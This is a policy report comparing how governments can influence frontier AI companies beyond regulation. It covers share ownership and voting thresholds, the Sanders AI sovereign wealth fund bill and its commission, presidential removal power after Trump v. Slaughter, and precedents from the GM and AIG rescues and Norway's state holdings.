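# Public influence over frontier AI companies beyond regulation: shares, board seats, purchasing and public funding compared

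## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and how to judge public influence over it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments can change what these companies build and release through regulation, which sets general rules, backed by penalties, for every company of a certain kind. They can also deal with a company directly, by owning its shares, appointing its directors, buying its products, funding its work or negotiating with its managers. This report calls each of these direct methods a lever.

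These forms of influence became a political issue in the United States in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, covers a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would move half the stock of certain AI companies into a public fund, as well as reported talks between President Trump and the industry about government stakes. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups the same year. How much influence a government gains from such measures depends on who makes the decisions inside the companies.

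### Who decides inside the company

Suppose a company plans to release a model that its own safety staff advise holding back (the "release case"). Company law determines who makes the final decision, and in the United States that is state law. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove them without giving a reason. The state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's tasks. The chief executive and the rest of the leadership team hire and manage the employees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, including, under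 the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, a sale of all or nearly all the company's assets. Shareholders have no right to run daily operations, and every other American state has a similar rule, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

A vote at a shareholders' meeting therefore seldom affects a model release. A shareholder who objects to one has to win board seats, the new directors have to outvote the old ones, and the board then has to overrule or replace the chief executive. This can be slow. Delaware lets a company split its board into three classes and elect one class a year, so even a shareholder with most of the votes may need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the directors. Going to court is no quicker, because judges leave a business decision alone if the directors made it with due care, in good faith and without a conflict of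 interest, even if it turns out badly. Directors may also rely in good faith on what executives tell them.

The law also allows a company's charter to give some of the board's powers to someone else, or to let one class of shares elect particular directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement. A trust elects most of the directors, and a single share held by the co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. On those matters, the co-founders could outvote an investor who owned every ordinary share.

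Executives make most of the decisions that matter for safety, and they make them early. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of an AI system as a series of choices: whether to build it for a given use, which data to collect, which architecture to pick, and what objective to train toward. A small number of people usually make these choices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions and points out that the earlier ones can make it inevitable. Any form of public influence that applies only at release comes after the company has already paid for development.

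For a release, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Under Anthropic's safety policy, some decisions go higher. The board and the trust must both approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

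### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance their company's stated benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

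This loosens the ordinary fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter. In his view, Elon Musk offered so much that the directors could not have refused, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

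In the release case, the public benefit corporation form lets the board hold the model back at a cost to profits but puts little pressure on it to do so. Directors owe no duty to individual members of the public, and their decision on how to balance profits against other interests stands if it is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of ordinary sound judgment. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over that balance. A government with a modest stake could therefore bring a suit that a citizen could not, but it would probably lose against a board that had read the safety staff's objections and released the model anyway. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more.

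### Regulation, levers and the appeal of levers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act are regulation. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices fit both. Such rules apply to every company that meets their definitions, and they bind directors without anyone having to win a boardroom vote, because a Delaware director may not break the law to make a profit. When the state uses a lever, it deals with one company as owner, appointer, customer, funder or negotiator, and has to get its way through votes, contract terms or bargaining power. Regulation and levers can overlap. The Sanders bill would be a statute, but once it passed, the government would act through its shares.

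People want ways to influence AI companies other than regulation partly because legislation is slow. By August 2026, sixteen months after issuing its framework, OpenAI was already preparing a replacement and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A statute written in the same detail in 2025 would have become outdated just as quickly. An owner or large customer that already has shares or a contract can act without waiting for a new law.

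Public influence is also attractive because so few people make the decisions that influence over a few boards would have a large effect, and because the stakes for everyone else are high. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and most of the people who would bear those risks have no vote in the company.

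Regulation is better suited to slowing AI development, because a general rule slows all the companies together. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said progress was too fast and none of them could slow down alone. Public influence over one company leaves its rivals free to carry on, unless the government has similar influence over them.

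### What accountability and legitimacy mean

More government influence over a company does not necessarily make the company more accountable. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible. In the release case, the actor might be the chief executive and the forum the board's safety committee. If the committee can question the executive but would never act on a bad answer, the relationship does not meet Bovens's definition.

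The definition also excludes transparency, consultation and control, which often go by the same name. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Asking citizens in advance what they want is consultation. Ordering a company to delay a model is control, and the order alone does not require anyone to explain anything. Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for it.

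A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people it binds authorised it, could follow the process behind it, and are served by the result. These three elements come from research on the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which rests on how well policies work. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, the quality of the decision-making process between the two. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

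Scholars often assume that good results can make up for weak participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot replace either, while bad procedure can cast doubt on both. If a president phones a chief executive and privately secures a delay to a dangerous model, the result may be good and the president was elected. But nobody else could follow the process or can later check whether the reason was safety or a favour to a competitor.

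### The chain from voter to company

In Bovens's account, political accountability runs along a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who pass much of it to ministers, who pass it on to civil servants and agencies. Those who receive power are supposed to explain their use of it to those who gave it to them. In the United States, voters choose both a Congress and a president, and agencies answer to both. A lever extends this chain from the agency to the company's board, and from the board to the executives.

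Control can weaken at each link. Voters choose a candidate every few years on many issues at once, and few are likely to choose on AI. Congress may write a broad mandate that leaves the agency to decide what the public interest is, or Congress and the president may want different things from the agency. The agency knows less about the model than the company does and depends on the company for much of what it learns. If the agency acts through a board seat, the director who fills it owes loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and learns about the model largely from management. By the time the release case reaches that director, a voter's wish for caution has passed through several people, any of whom could have failed to pass it on. A longer chain also makes it easier to shift blame. If the release goes wrong, the executives can blame the government's director, and the agency can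 blame the executives.

### The case against more government influence

Critics of these levers argue that they give power over a company to whoever holds office rather than to the public. A regulator has to write a general rule, publish it and defend it in court. An official who votes shares or awards contracts has more discretion, and can use it to reward a friendly company or punish a critical one without changing any published rule. Officials would be especially tempted to do this with frontier AI companies, because these companies' products answer people's questions about politics, including questions about the government. The next administration also inherits the levers intact, and it may be one that their creators feared.

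The government's own interests may also differ from the public's. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. In the release case, a treasury that owns shares gains when the model ships on time, so it has a financial reason to side with the executives against the safety staff.

Supporters can answer that the present arrangement also concentrates power, in founders and executives whom voters cannot remove, while officials at least face elections. That is true, but elections are a weak check on a single shareholder vote that few people heard about. The objection is strongest against levers that one person can use in private, because even a strong lever of that kind can leave the public with very little control. It is weaker where a statute limits what the lever can be used for,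 where several bodies have to agree, and where the holder must publish its reasons.

### Five questions

Five questions distinguish a lever's strength from the public's control over it. The first three are about what the lever can do, and the last two are about whether anyone outside the government can check it. The release case is a demanding test of a lever on all five questions, because time is short and the important evidence is inside the company. A lever that fails this test may still work on slower decisions, such as the yearly budget for safety research. The right-hand column of the table gives the answers when no public lever exists and no regulation forbids the release.

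| Question | What to look for | The release case with no public lever |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the lever? | A president, an agency, an independent fund, or citizens themselves | Nobody in government; the executives decide, under the board |
| Which decisions does it reach? | Only large corporate changes, or also training, release, permitted uses and safety spending | None; the company makes all of them |
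| How fast does it act? | Whether the holder can step in before the release | It cannot act, while executives can approve a release at short notice |
| What can the public see? | Votes, contract terms, and the reasons for them | What the company chooses to publish or the law makes it disclose |
| How can voters correct its use? | Elections, legislative oversight, courts | They have nothing to correct, and can only press for new laws |

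## Voting shares: how a public stake turns into control

A government that owns enough voting shares can choose a company's board and, through it, stop a model release. The number of shares the government needs depends on the kind of vote, how many other shareholders take part, and whether some shares carry more votes than others.

### What 5, 10, 33, 50 and 51 percent of the votes can do

Under Delaware's default rules, the director candidates with the most votes win, and only votes cast count. Removing a director, merging with another company, changing the charter or selling nearly all the assets takes a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The board must propose a merger or charter change before shareholders can approve it.

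Low turnout therefore helps a large shareholder win seats but does not help it remove directors. For example, if a government has 50 percent of the votes and holders of 90 percent of the other votes take part, the government casts 50 votes against at most 45. Its 52.6 percent of the votes cast is enough to fill every seat up for election. If turnout is full and all other shareholders vote together against the government, the result is a tie. The sitting directors then stay in office, and a Delaware court can appoint a custodian for the company.

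With exactly half the votes, the government can block a merger but needs at least one more share on its side to pass one. With 51 percent, it needs no other shareholder's vote. It can elect the whole board and, if the board is not split into classes, remove directors without giving a reason. Unless the charter forbids it, the government can do this in writing, without a shareholders' meeting.

The table compares the five stakes when holders of 90 percent of the other votes take part.

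| Government's share of all votes | Its share of votes cast | Support it needs from other voters to win a two-sided board election | Support the company needs from other voters to pass a merger the government opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 43.8% | 61.7% |
| 33% | 35.4% | 22.6% | 82.9% |
| 50% | 52.6% | None | Cannot pass |
| 51% | 53.6% | None | Cannot pass |

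A stake of 5 or 10 percent normally cannot elect a director on its own, though it can decide a close contest. The exception is when a company's charter allows cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. If ten seats are open, a stake above one-eleventh of the votes (9.1 percent) then secures one. Few large companies allow cumulative voting.

A 33 percent stake comes close to a veto where the charter requires a two-thirds majority, because a proposal the holder opposes needs 99.5 percent of the remaining votes to pass. The holder can also win elections outright if less than about half of the other votes are present.

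### How supervoting shares break the link between ownership and votes

These figures assume one vote per share. Founders of technology companies often hold supervoting shares, which carry several votes each. If the public owns 88 of a company's 100 shares, with one vote each, and the founders own the other 12, with ten votes each, the founders have 120 of the 208 votes, or 57.7 percent.

A government that bought 50 of the ordinary shares would own half of this company but have only 24 percent of the votes. If it bought all 88, it would have 42.3 percent, and the founders, who own 12 percent of the company, could still outvote it. Anthropic's co-founders get the same protection from their single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Where a charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, a government needs shares of that class to vote for those seats.

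### What the Sanders bill would take

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a tax that companies pay in stock. Each company would issue new shares of every class to the Treasury, in proportion to its existing shares "by class of interest", until the Treasury held 50 percent of the total. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the treasury or to citizens.

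A company has to double its share count to give the government a half stake. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. Someone who owned 10 percent before the tax would own 5 percent afterwards. The duty to issue the shares overrides the company's charter, including any cap on the number of shares and any shareholder right to approve new ones.

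The company could not shrink the fund's half by issuing more stock later. For every new share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would owe the fund another, even if the employee's stock option predated the law. Buying back shares before the tax would not reduce the tax. Buying them back afterwards could give the fund a majority. If the fund held 100 of 200 shares and the company bought back two from other shareholders, the fund would own 50.5 percent. The penalty for underpaying is based on a 60 percent stake, which would also give the fund a majority.

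The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations (individual calculations). The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training methods improved. Because the training threshold applies only to AI services, a chipmaker or robot manufacturer could owe half its stock without having trained a large model.

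Covered companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. They could not run another kind of business, invest in one, share directors with one or have one as an owner. Google would have to split its AI work from its search engine. Read literally, the rule would also make Amazon, which is mostly a retailer and cloud provider, give up its shares in Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, would oversee the separation. The tax would be due at the deadline even if a company had not finished separating.

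### What "by class" means for founders

The bill does not mention founders or supervoting shares, so its effect on them has to be inferred from the words "by class". In the example above, the company would issue 88 ordinary and 12 supervoting shares to the fund. The fund would then have 208 of 416 votes, exactly half. The founders' share of the votes would drop from 57.7 to 28.8 percent, and the other shareholders would have 21.2 percent. The founders could no longer outvote the fund, and could tie with it only if every other shareholder voted with them.

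This result holds only if the fund's supervoting shares keep their extra votes. Charters commonly convert such shares into ordinary ones when they pass to someone outside the founders' circle. The bill overrides charter limits on issuing shares but has no clause about conversion. If the fund's 12 supervoting shares became ordinary, it would own half the company but hold 32.5 percent of the votes, compared with the founders' 39 percent. The Treasury could argue that "exact proportion" by class rules out conversion, but the founders would have strong reason to contest this in court.

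Shares that elect particular directors could produce a deadlock. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board through its own class of stock. If the fund received half of that class, neither side could fill a seat without the other, and the sitting directors would stay on. The fund would also receive a match for the co-founders' special share. If the charter gives 50.1 percent of the votes to the class as a whole, the two shares would split that figure, and the fund would reach 50 percent once its ordinary shares were added. If the charter gives 50.1 percent to each share, the two together would carry 100.2 percent of the votes, which is impossible. The bill leaves such details to Treasury regulations, so an official who answers to the president could decide who controls a company.

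### The commission that would cast the votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists that congressional leaders submit. The Senate majority leader would supply names for the chair and for the seats reserved for labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply names for the vice-chair and for the seats reserved for fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

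Commissioners would serve five years. They could not hold a financial interest in a covered company, have worked for one in the two years before appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. The last rule would protect against commissioners favouring a future employer, but it might also deter people with recent AI experience, whom the commission would need to question a company's technical staff.

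The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also have to put as many representatives on each board as its shares could elect. The bill does not guarantee half the seats, although The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, an early news report, described this as "equal board representation". With half the votes, the fund could win all the seats or none, depending on turnout.

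Once elected, the representatives would be free of much of a director's ordinary fiduciary duty. They could pursue the five goals even if doing so harmed the company, and nobody could sue them for it. The bill would also protect the whole board when its actions follow the same clause. Directors of a public benefit corporation can already weigh other interests against profit, but this bill would let the fund's directors put those interests first.

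That freedom also makes the representatives harder to hold to account. The bill does not rank the five goals, and they often conflict. A representative could cite public safety to defend delaying a model, or financial solvency to defend releasing it. Other shareholders would have little chance of challenging either choice in court, so the commission would be the main body that could impose consequences.

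The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies, or have that effect. This protects customers from a government-run cartel, but it could also prevent a joint slowdown, the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. Leaders of the largest laboratories have said that none of them can slow down alone, and a shareholder with half of each company would be well placed to slow them together. A company that wanted to keep going could argue that simultaneous delays are coordination that the bill prohibits.

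### How democratic the arrangement would be

The commission, rather than citizens, would vote the shares under the bill announced in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Associated Press, 2026). The bill gives citizens no way to instruct the commission and does not require it to consult them. The announcement's main claim is that the bill would give the American people control over AI's future, but their influence would run through the president and Congress, as it does with any other agency.

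Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes the senator as saying that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now." The comparison is fair to a point, since voters have no say over today's boards. The bill would also require the commission to publish how it voted on every matter at least once a quarter. The commission would not have to give its reasons, and the record could appear well after a vote had taken effect.

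Disclosure of what happens inside the boardroom is weaker, apparently because of a drafting mistake. The bill requires a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Taken literally, these clauses mean the report would cover nobody, and would leave out the fund's actual representatives, who would be closest to decisions about models.

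Sanders's office also calls the lists of nominees bipartisan, but the bill does not require them to be. One party can hold both the Senate majority and the speakership, as the Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill. For five of the seats, the leader has to consult a committee's senior members from both parties, but the minority cannot insist on a name. The limit of four members per party would still force a dominant party to choose three commissioners from outside the party, though these could be independents or members of the other party who agreed with it.

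### Whether the president could fire the commissioners

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same wording in the law that governs the FTC. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), arose because President Trump had fired two Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds. Six justices held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable by the president at will. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners.

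The majority argues that presidential control makes the use of executive power more accountable. If the president can dismiss everyone who uses that power, voters know whom to blame when it is used badly. Responsibility is less clear when a commission's members are hard to dismiss. Supporters of independent commissions worry that a president will use the power of dismissal to make officials serve the president's own interests. That worry is serious for a fund that owns half of the country's AI companies.

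The decision does not settle whether members of the Sanders commission could keep their protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the powers that the Court treats as executive as writing regulations for private parties, deciding cases and suing in the government's name. The commission would do none of these, and its defenders could argue that voting shares is what any owner does. But it would sit inside the Treasury and use shares obtained by compulsion to pursue goals that Congress had set. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI fund has no such tradition, so its commissioners would probably lose their protection.

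Losing the removal clause would probably not end the commission. In similar cases, the Supreme Court has struck down the invalid clause and left the rest of the law in force. The fund would still own half of each company, but the president could fire any commissioner who voted against the president's wishes. Replacements would have to come from the congressional lists, which would limit the president's choice somewhat. But the bill sets no quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a decision, so a president could dismiss opponents and leave the remaining commissioners to vote the shares.

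Congress could partly fix this with quorum rules and supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service suggests as ways to limit a president's control over commissions. If the Sanders commission needed five votes out of seven, no party could act alone, because each is limited to four members. But the commission would act more slowly, and a president who wanted it to do nothing could fire enough members to stop it from acting.

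### Objections to the bill

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The bill offers no compensation for the shares, which Sanders's office values at $7 trillion. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking.

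Supporters can reply that the bill imposes a tax, and that courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. Existing shareholders would also keep all their shares, although each share would represent half as much of the company. But companies would pay this tax in ownership and votes, and one of the bill's stated purposes is control over those companies. Calling the measure a tax also creates a problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax, such as a tax on property, among the states by population. That may be why the bill describes the measure as an excise on AI "activity". If a court ordered compensation at market value, the government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the shares or give up the plan.

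Other critics object to political control. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned of "corporate-government fusion" and of a state that could use AI to control information. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote that Sanders "wants political control" of the companies, The Center Square reported, and added that Trump's own purchases of stakes in private companies had "opened the door" to the proposal.

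Sanders answers that a handful of billionaires already has this power and that a public body should share it. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes more generally and argue that critics overlook their "civic dividends". But *Slaughter* has strengthened Sacks's objection since he raised it. The bill's main protection against a president who wanted to influence what AI models tell people was a commission that the president could not easily fire.

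The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects the bill to fail for nearly the opposite reason. He told The Center Square that the "tech oligarchs" would stay in control and that the government would only gain a conflict of interest as their regulator. He is probably too pessimistic about control if the supervoting shares keep their votes, because a fund with half the votes could block any merger and would need little help to win a board election. If the shares converted, he could well be right.

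The conflict of interest would exist either way, because once voters expected payments from the fund, commissioners and members of Congress would have a reason to want products released on schedule. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which Sanders's office expects to pay for more than $1,000 per person at the start. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Schneier would prefer to tax the companies' profits and have the government build its own public AI system.

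Economic critics expect less investment, and the rule on later share issues gives them a good argument. Suppose a company with 200 shares, half of them in the fund, wants to sell a new investor a 10 percent stake. Under the rule, it has to sell the investor 25 new shares and give the fund another 25. The earlier private owners drop from 50 percent to 40, while the fund stays at 50 without paying anything. Without the rule, both would drop to 45. The threshold also creates a problem for young companies, whose owners would lose half of the business once receipts passed $200 million. Investors would take that into account years in advance.

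Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that companies might move abroad and that the tax would lower the valuations behind the $7 trillion estimate. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally remain liable if its old shareholders still held most of the stock, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. This rule would cover existing companies better than companies founded abroad. Sanders might also accept some loss of investment, since his press release says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

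The American Action Forum adds that government directors with the same goals in every boardroom would tend to vote alike and weaken competition, despite the bill's ban on coordination. It also expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for barriers against new rivals. Its claim that common ownership is generally illegal goes too far, because index funds lawfully own shares in competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which it cites, bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The commission could comply by appointing different people to each board, but their goals would still come from the same source. The think tank is right that the ban on coordination would be hard to enforce.

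### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors at that point, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Smaller public stakes, which OpenAI and President Trump have both discussed, have wider support but would not necessarily come with voting rights.

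### The release case

Suppose the bill has become law and a company plans to release a model in three weeks, against the advice of its own safety staff. If the fund has only just received its shares, it has no directors on the board. With exactly half the votes, it cannot remove the existing directors without help from another shareholder, and it may have to wait months for the next annual meeting. Until then, the commission can only ask the company to delay the release.

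If the fund has already won a majority of the board, however, its directors could question the safety staff and order a delay the same day, and shareholders could not successfully sue them for putting public safety ahead of profit. If the fund has only a minority of seats, its directors could read the evidence and argue for a delay, but the other directors could outvote them. The fund's power over a release therefore depends mostly on board elections held before anyone knew about the model.

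Directors with a majority could also approve the release and cite the company's solvency as the reason. If a rival was about to release a similar model, the ban on coordination might discourage the commission from seeking a delay at both companies. If the president wanted the model released, or wanted it held back for political reasons, the threat of dismissal could determine how the commission instructed its directors.

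The public would learn little about this at the time, because a board's decision on a release is not a shareholder vote and would not appear in the commission's quarterly record. Voters who disliked the outcome could punish the president or their members of Congress at the next election, which might be two years after the release.

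## What governments have done with voting shares

Governments that have held large voting stakes have mostly promised not to run the companies. The US government made that promise at General Motors and the insurer AIG after the 2008 financial crisis. Norway promises the same for the companies it owns at home and the thousands of foreign companies in which its oil fund holds shares. The Sanders bill would instead instruct the government's directors to pursue public goals. Past cases mostly show what happens when a government has votes but doesn't try to run the company.

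### General Motors

General Motors (GM) filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, and the US Treasury became the main owner of the company that emerged. The Treasury used money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue fund Congress had created in October 2008. It spent $81.1 billion on the car industry and received 60.8 percent of GM and 9.85 percent of Chrysler, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

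The Treasury had enough votes to control GM's board but chose to restrain itself. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) sets out the four principles the Treasury adopted. The government would be a "reluctant shareholder" and sell its shares as soon as was practical. It could set conditions before it invested, but afterwards it would stay out of day-to-day management and put no government employees on boards. It would vote only on core matters, such as major transactions and the choice of directors.

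The government still had a large say in who ran GM. By June 2010, all 13 directors had joined since November 2008, and the government had designated ten of them. Its most forceful intervention came before it owned any shares. In March 2009, while GM was seeking more loans, the Obama administration asked the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and he did. Boards also changed at banks where the government had designated no directors. Ten of Bank of America's 13 directors were new, as were eight of Citigroup's 15. A company that needs public money to survive will accept demands that a shareholder would struggle to win by voting. A frontier AI company with plenty of private investors would be under much less pressure.

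The principles applied to the Treasury but not to Congress. In June 2009, Representative Barney Frank, whose House committee oversaw the rescue, persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his district, without any shareholder vote. Members of Congress could just as easily make such a request of an AI company in which the government held a large stake.

The Treasury began selling its GM shares as soon as it could. In November 2010 it sold about 412 million shares for $13.5 billion, which cut its stake to 32 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2013). It sold the last shares in December 2013. The investment achieved its purpose of keeping GM alive, but the report's 2014 edition puts the final shortfall on GM at $10.5 billion.

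Throughout the years of public ownership, some of GM's older cars also had a defective ignition switch that could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that staff had handled complaints about the cars for years but that the board did not learn of the problem until that February. The directors chosen by the government therefore did not know about the defect while the Treasury held shares, although they had the power to order a recall.

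### The AIG trust

In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse. In return, AIG issued stock carrying about 77.9 percent of its votes to a trust, which held it for the Treasury's benefit. Yale's New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections* gives the stock's price as $500,000 plus the commitment to lend.

Three trustees cast the votes. The New York Fed chose them in consultation with the Treasury, and all three had led large companies. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a trust avoided conflicts of interest, since the Federal Reserve also supervises banks and sets interest rates. The trust agreement gave the trustees "absolute discretion and control" over the stock and barred the New York Fed from influencing their votes, though they needed its approval to sell.

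The trustees were independent, but the first three, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), told a House committee that they had to vote in the Treasury's best interests and aim to maximise the value of the stock. They could have opposed a dangerous product if it threatened the share price, but the agreement gave them no separate duty to protect the public.

The trust protected AIG from politicians better than the Sanders commission could protect an AI company, because no president could dismiss a trustee over a vote. But the trustees had only a weak link to voters, since neither voters nor Congress had chosen them. When asked who oversaw the trust, the New York Fed said the trustees were fully independent and legally bound to serve taxpayers. Congress could question them, as it did in 2009, but it had few consequences to impose, so their accountability was weak in Bovens's terms.

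### Who watched the rescue

Congress set up more oversight for the 2008 rescue than for any of the government's present shareholdings. A special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter, a congressional panel reviewed the programme, and GAO audited it (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). The law required a GAO report at least every 60 days. GAO's auditors also read the letters and emails that members of Congress and other officials had sent to GM and Chrysler, to find out how much outside pressure the companies faced.

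This oversight still left gaps. In 2009 the inspector general told Congress that taxpayers were not learning what the rescued companies did with their money. In 2010 GAO concluded that a government that owns shares needs a plan for handling the conflict between its roles as owner and regulator, and a better way of explaining its decisions to the public. The watchdogs checked whether the programme followed the law and protected taxpayers' money, so they had no particular reason to ask about ignition switches.

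Roytburg counts 30 deals, worth about $26.7 billion at the time of investment, in which the government has taken shares or something similar since the start of President Trump's second term. No inspector general or oversight panel is dedicated to these deals, and the government keeps no single list of them. A public stake in an AI company, if taken the same way, would initially get less scrutiny than the GM stake did.

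### Norway's state-owned companies

Norway has owned large companies for much longer, and it separates ownership from management more formally. The state holds 67 percent of Equinor, the oil and gas producer. The government explains in a white paper to parliament why it owns each company and what it expects from the company. The responsible ministry votes the shares at the general meeting.

Ministers and the civil servants who manage the state's holdings stay off the boards. The state also regulates these companies, so an official on a board would have to serve both the company and the regulator. A minister who took part in business decisions would have to answer for them in parliament, and managers could blame the minister when a decision went wrong.

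Norwegian law makes the general meeting a company's highest authority, so the state could do more with its 67 percent of the votes. In 2009 and 2010, environmental groups asked the shareholders of Equinor, then called Statoil, to pull the company out of oil sands in Canada. The state voted against them, arguing that the investment was a matter for the board. The dispute was about climate damage rather than an unsafe product, but it resembles the release case in that an owner with enough votes to stop a project left the decision to management.

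### How Norway's oil fund votes on AI

The Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests Norway's petroleum income abroad. It is worth $2.3 trillion and holds small stakes in more than 7,000 companies, including most of the listed companies that build AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, a unit of the central bank, casts the fund's votes and publishes them five days before each meeting (*Vår stemmegivning*, "Our voting"). It usually gives a reason when it opposes management or rejects a shareholder's proposal. This disclosure is earlier and fuller than the Sanders bill would require.

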